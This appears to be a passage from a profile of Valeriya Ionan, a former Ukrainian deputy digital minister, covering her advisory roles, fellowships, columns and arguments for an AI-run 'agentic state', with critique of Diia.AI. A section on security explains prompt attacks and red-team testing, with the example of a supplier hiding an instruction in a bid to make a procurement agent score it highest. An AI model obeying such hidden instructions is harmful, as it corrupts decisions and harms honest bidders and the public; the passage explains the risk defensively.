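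She gave no reason for leaving in the parts of the post that dev.ua quoted. She wrote that taking the job had been "the right choice" and that her team had made Ukraine known as "the most digital and innovative country in the world". As Fedorov's adviser on innovation, digitalisation and global partnerships, she planned to look for foreign money and partners for WINWIN, help coordinate the ministry's main areas of work, and promote Brave1 abroad. Brave1 is a state programme that gives defence startups grants, data and software.

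Oleksandr Bornyakov took over Ionan's title. After parliament approved a new cabinet on 17 July 2025, Fedorov announced five new deputy ministers and named Bornyakov the deputy for European integration, according to Ukrainian News' *Cabinet appoints 5 new Digital Transformation Deputy Ministers*. Ionan's work with the chief digital transformation officers seems to have gone to one of the five, Zoriana Stetsiuk, who became responsible for dealing with the heads of digital transformation in government bodies. Olha Krevska, who held Ionan's old post by August 2026, is at least the second person to hold it since Ionan left.

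### Adviser to two ministries

Fedorov left the digital ministry on 13 January 2026 and became defence minister the next day, while Bornyakov became acting digital minister, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* (2026). Fedorov then made Ionan his adviser on international projects at the defence ministry. He wanted more foreign military aid that year and long-term alliances with countries, funds and technology companies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said work had begun with an audit of existing international projects. Its statement describes plans and does not name a project that Ionan leads, so she cannot be credited with any particular agreement.

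Fedorov was defence minister for six months. A Kyiv Post editors' note to Nahaylo (2026), *Who Is Mykhailo Fedorov?*, dated his resignation to 15 July, but an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026), described it as a dismissal in the reshuffle of 16 July. Protesters in Kyiv and other cities demanded his return. Parliament approved a new cabinet under Serhii Koretskyi on 16 July but put off choosing a defence minister (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian parliament appoints new Cabinet, delays decision on defense minister*, 2026). On 20 July the cabinet temporarily gave the job to a deputy minister, Yevhen Khmara (Oliynyk, *Ukrainian government appoints Khmara as acting defence minister*, 2026). It is unclear whether Khmara still held it in December.

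In the same reshuffle, Oksana Ferchuk, who had been the defence ministry's deputy minister for digital development, replaced Bornyakov as head of the digital ministry, according to Censor.NET's *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026). Bornyakov said as he left the ministry that "the system can no longer be switched off", a remark ZN.ua used in its headline. Ekonomichna Pravda asked whether the ministry would keep its pace and influence without Fedorov.

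After these changes, it is unclear whether Ionan still holds her advisory posts. In August 2026 her Atlantic Council biography still listed her as a voluntary adviser to the defence minister and the digital ministry, but it may predate the reshuffle. In November the news outlet 24 Kanal introduced her as a technology entrepreneur, an expert in innovation and AI, and a former deputy minister, without mentioning either post. The defence post has probably ended, because Fedorov chose her for it personally. Her position at the digital ministry could have continued under Ferchuk, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

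### Fellowships, podcast and business

Ionan's other roles do not depend on who is in government. She is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Eurasia and Europe centres. She is also a senior fellow for peace, AI and defence, and digital governance at Friends of Europe, a think tank in Brussels. The Atlantic Council lists her as holding a Yale peace fellowship in 2026.

Two of her articles for Friends of Europe, both from 2026, set out her views on AI in government. A later article in the same series, *Europe must learn to operate under permanent strategic pressure* (2026), is by Gábor Iklódy, a former NATO official who is also a senior fellow at Friends of Europe.

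Both of her articles grew out of interviews for her podcast, *FORWARD with Valeriya Ionan*, which had six episodes by May 2026. She talks to investors, entrepreneurs and officials about how foreign capital enters Ukraine and other emerging markets, and how Ukrainian companies expand abroad. The subject is close to her consulting work for governments, international organisations and technology companies.

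She has also gone back to starting businesses. In her 24 Kanal column of 12 November 2026, she wrote that she was running several, working on robotics and writing a book. The only one she described in detail is Pomplia and Friends, a children's brand that combines printed books and play and plans to add AI learning tools. The idea came from asking how to raise a child who will live with AI. Her small team uses AI for design, marketing and app development. She gave no sales figures.

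### The argument for an agentic state

An AI agent is a program that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps, instead of only answering a question. In an "agentic state", agents would do much of the government's administrative work. Fedorov adopted the term while he was still digital minister. In the second half of 2025, he told a technology conference in Lviv that Ukraine was working on "the world's first agentic state", where AI would make decisions and deliver services, according to The Record's *Ukraine's digital chief pushes for AI-first state amid war and cyberthreats*.

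In *The agentic state*, Ionan argues that the countries with the most advanced digital governments may be the least prepared for AI agents. They have spent two decades training officials, shaping what citizens expect and winning political support for one way of working, and they find it hard to give up because it works. A country that is still building its digital government can go straight to the new model.

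Ionan argues that AI agents require a new model because they change how the state delivers a service, while earlier technology changed how people reached it. When a form moves from a counter to a website, for example, an official may still have to process it. If an AI agent can do the processing, the government has to ask whether it needs the procedure.

She also expects agents to ease shortages of skilled staff, which she calls one of the state's biggest constraints. Agents could find suppliers and check that bids comply with the rules. Anti-corruption bodies could monitor spending continuously instead of auditing it periodically. Citizens could have an agent deal with the bureaucracy for them.

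Ionan advises European governments to build shared platforms and standards centrally, and to let individual institutions try the tools so that they become informed customers. She says governments must also decide what to build themselves, what to open to the market and what to regulate. Otherwise they may come to depend on outside platforms whose interests differ from the public's. She does not say which services belong in each group.

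The paradox came from Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, whom she interviewed for the podcast. Ionan added the case of Ukraine, which fits it awkwardly. Ukraine came fifth in the UN's 2024 index of online services, as she noted in a 24 Kanal column, *Українські IT-компанії можуть створити аналог "Дії" для інших країн* (2026), so if advanced digital states are the least ready, Ukraine should be one of them. Ionan argues that Ukraine avoided fixed habits because it kept rethinking its services from users' needs. Her claim is hard to test, because she could explain any advanced state's success with agents in the same way. The article does not compare how quickly different countries have adopted agents.

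The war may also explain Ukraine's rapid adoption of AI. In November 2026 the country's chief AI officer told Euronews (2026) that the need to keep essential services running had sped up adoption. Ionan says that the war is only part of what makes Ukraine different, and that it mattered because officials learned to adapt under pressure, for example by moving critical systems to the cloud within days. But if that pressure was the main cause, a European government at peace would struggle to copy the result. D'Anieri (2026) is more cautious than Ionan. In *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield*, he recommends the Ukrainian approach to Western countries but doubts that many will deploy AI as aggressively, and thinks the ministry might have moved more slowly without the invasion.

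D'Anieri also quotes Ionan's claim that agents can manage complexity "at a scale no workforce can match". He is associate director of the Atlantic Council centre where she is a fellow, so his support is not fully independent.

### Diia.AI and the income report

The working example of an agentic state is Diia.AI, a chat service that the ministry launched in autumn 2025. In *Building the agentic state*, Ionan describes its first service, a report on a person's income from tax records. Someone who needs the report, perhaps for a visa application, asks for it in ordinary words and receives it without having to know which agency holds the data or where to find the form. The ministry wants people to be able to get any government service this way, by voice or text.

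Most of the article relays what Bornyakov, then acting minister, said in an episode of the podcast. He said the ministry writes a strategy only after a proof of concept has worked. The ministry followed the same order for AI rules, with voluntary tools before a law.

The income report was a sensible place to start because the state already has the data and the agent does not have to judge whether the person deserves anything. For the same reasons, it is weak evidence for Ionan's larger claim. By her own distinction, it mainly changes how people reach a service, since the chat gives easier access to tax records that already existed. Choosing a supplier or flagging an official for corruption requires judgement, and a mistake can lose someone a contract or damage their reputation.

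Ukraine has also started to use AI for decisions of that kind. D'Anieri reports that by June 2026 Fedorov had announced that the defence ministry would rely on AI to process battlefield data and determine which drones to buy. The aim was to choose more effective drones and reduce opportunities for corruption. The plan closely resembles Ionan's procurement example, and she was advising the ministry at the time, but nothing connects her with the project.

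Ionan argues that Ukraine already has the infrastructure for an agentic state, because Diia has 24 million users and "virtually every adult Ukrainian" is used to dealing with the state through it. The second claim is overstated, since a large minority in the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology's 2025 survey did not use digital government services. Her point that Ukraine can add agents to a service people already use is still reasonable, given how many people tried the agent in the Diia app in its first month. But she treats an advanced digital government as an advantage here, which is hard to reconcile with the paradox in her other article.

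Diia.AI also shows how hard it is to decide what a state should build itself. According to D'Anieri, the Ukrainian company Kitsoft built it on Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 model. Ukraine's best-known government AI agent thus began on the kind of outside platform that Ionan warns about, though she does not mention Google's role. She does describe the ministry's plan to reduce this dependence. Ukraine is developing its own language model, Siaivo, and an "AI factory" that will give government bodies computing power inside the country, with Nvidia and HP as partners. Bornyakov told her that sovereignty meant secure access to technology through open partnerships, and that closed systems have historically lost to open ones.

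He also wanted the ministry to pay for its own development by charging companies for services they find useful, so that it would no longer need outside programmes. That would be a big change from Ionan's time running Diia.Education and Diia.Business, which relied on Swiss, British and corporate money.

### Privacy, security and error

Ionan's two articles deal mainly with the danger of moving too slowly. She argues that a government will lose trust if it treats AI agents as a routine upgrade while citizens get better service from private companies. Her proposals on platforms and informed customers also address the risk of becoming dependent on a supplier. She says much less about what happens when an agent fails or someone attacks it.

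Fedorov has been franker about this. He told The Record that Ukraine had delayed some AI projects after red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. He named prompt attacks as one of the main threats. In these, an attacker writes text that tricks the AI into ignoring its instructions, leaking data or producing something harmful. An AI agent is more exposed than a simple chatbot because it can act on what it reads. In procurement, for instance, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in a bid telling the agent to give that bid the highest score.

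The ministry appointed a deputy minister for cybersecurity and cloud technology, and Fedorov said its new system meant that "everything we launch can be independently tested". The delays suggest that the tests had some effect. They also complicate Ionan's praise of speed, since Ukraine had to slow down to make some of its systems safe. She says Siaivo's developers have considered security, but neither article mentions the delayed projects or prompt attacks.

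Errors by AI agents are hard to find. Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI department, told The Record that there were no established methods for testing AI in Ukrainian. Testing is more difficult because many people also speak Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. An agent could work well for someone who writes standard Ukrainian but misunderstand someone who uses Surzhyk. Ionan does not discuss how often agents make mistakes, who is responsible for them or how a citizen could have a decision reversed.

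This also bears on her argument about staff, because AI agents may ease a shortage of clerks while worsening the shortage of experts. In 2025, an assistant on Diia already handled more than half of incoming enquiries, which human operators used to answer. But testing agents, investigating complaints and correcting mistakes requires specialists, and the ministry already lacked enough of them to staff an AI regulator.

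Privacy is the largest omission. An agent that handles any service in one conversation would need access to records that separate agencies now hold, and monitoring continuously for corruption means continuously collecting data about people. D'Anieri expects concerns about data privacy and platform security to grow if the rapid launches continue. He suggests that Western governments pilot an agent on one narrow task, such as a tax document, with safeguards for the data. This is close to how Diia.AI began, and more cautious than Ionan's call to rethink government as a whole.

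D'Anieri calls Ukraine "primed to be a testing ground" for AI beyond drones. The Order of Malta, a Catholic humanitarian order, has warned against such testing. *Order of Malta Calls for Human-Centered AI to Support Ukraine's Recovery* (Makarevych, 2026) reports that international leaders at a meeting in Kyiv on 2 July 2026 said AI must serve people rather than power. The disagreement matters most for people who have lost their homes or documents in the war. They stand to gain a lot from faster services, but they may be the least able to refuse a new system or challenge its mistakes.

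### Columns for 24 Kanal

In her column of 12 November 2026, Ionan describes the AI tools she uses in her own work, which she calls an "invisible workforce". Perplexity, an AI search service, prepares a morning briefing on news and research, and she checks the original sources for whatever matters. She uses Claude as a chief operating officer to organise tasks, suggest priorities and keep track of next steps. Other agents prepare her for meetings, and a browser with a built-in assistant compares documents and carries out some actions online. She says she would once have needed a much larger team to run so many projects at once.

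Her main practical advice is to give chatbots personal context. Without it, a chatbot asked to plan a user's week will produce a generic plan. She recommends writing a "Personal AI Constitution", a document that records a person's goals, values, projects and rules for working with AI. She advises users to keep it themselves rather than rely on the memory of ChatGPT or Claude, so that they can switch to a better model without starting again and choose what to share with each service. She sees a particular opportunity for women who want to start a business, because AI lowers the cost of a first attempt, though it does not guarantee success.

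Ionan is more careful about control in the column than in her articles on government. She keeps decisions and responsibility for herself, and describes agents that operate a computer as working under human supervision. She also wants users to decide which information each tool receives. These rules would be even more useful when the state runs the agent and already holds the records, because citizens then have less choice.

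Her column of 24 November is about selling Ukraine's experience abroad. It opens with a Ukrainian technology company that has a good meeting with a foreign government but wins no contract. She writes that this may be because the company explained what it could build but not what would change for the country. She advises companies to show governments how a service could work, perhaps with a prototype. For instance, a developer of medical systems could propose a single continuous route for patients through the health service. Her models include Nortal, an Estonian company that promotes personalised public services, and The Agentic State, an initiative run by Ilves and Manuel Kilian, whom she calls colleagues and friends.

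Ionan has a commercial interest in this argument, since she advises governments and technology companies. She also writes in the column that she and colleagues from the foreign ministry jointly led Ukraine's side of the relaunch of the Tallinn Mechanism for cyber aid, whereas the defence ministry credited her only with contributing to it.

The best-known attempt to export Diia, Ukraine's state app, was Estonia's mRiik. Estonia built and tested an early prototype based on Diia, but then changed its approach to development. Ionan says it is correct to treat the project only as a pilot. She concludes that working technology is often not the most important part of a sale to a government, and that a sale also needs local partners, an agreed plan and institutions willing to change how they work.
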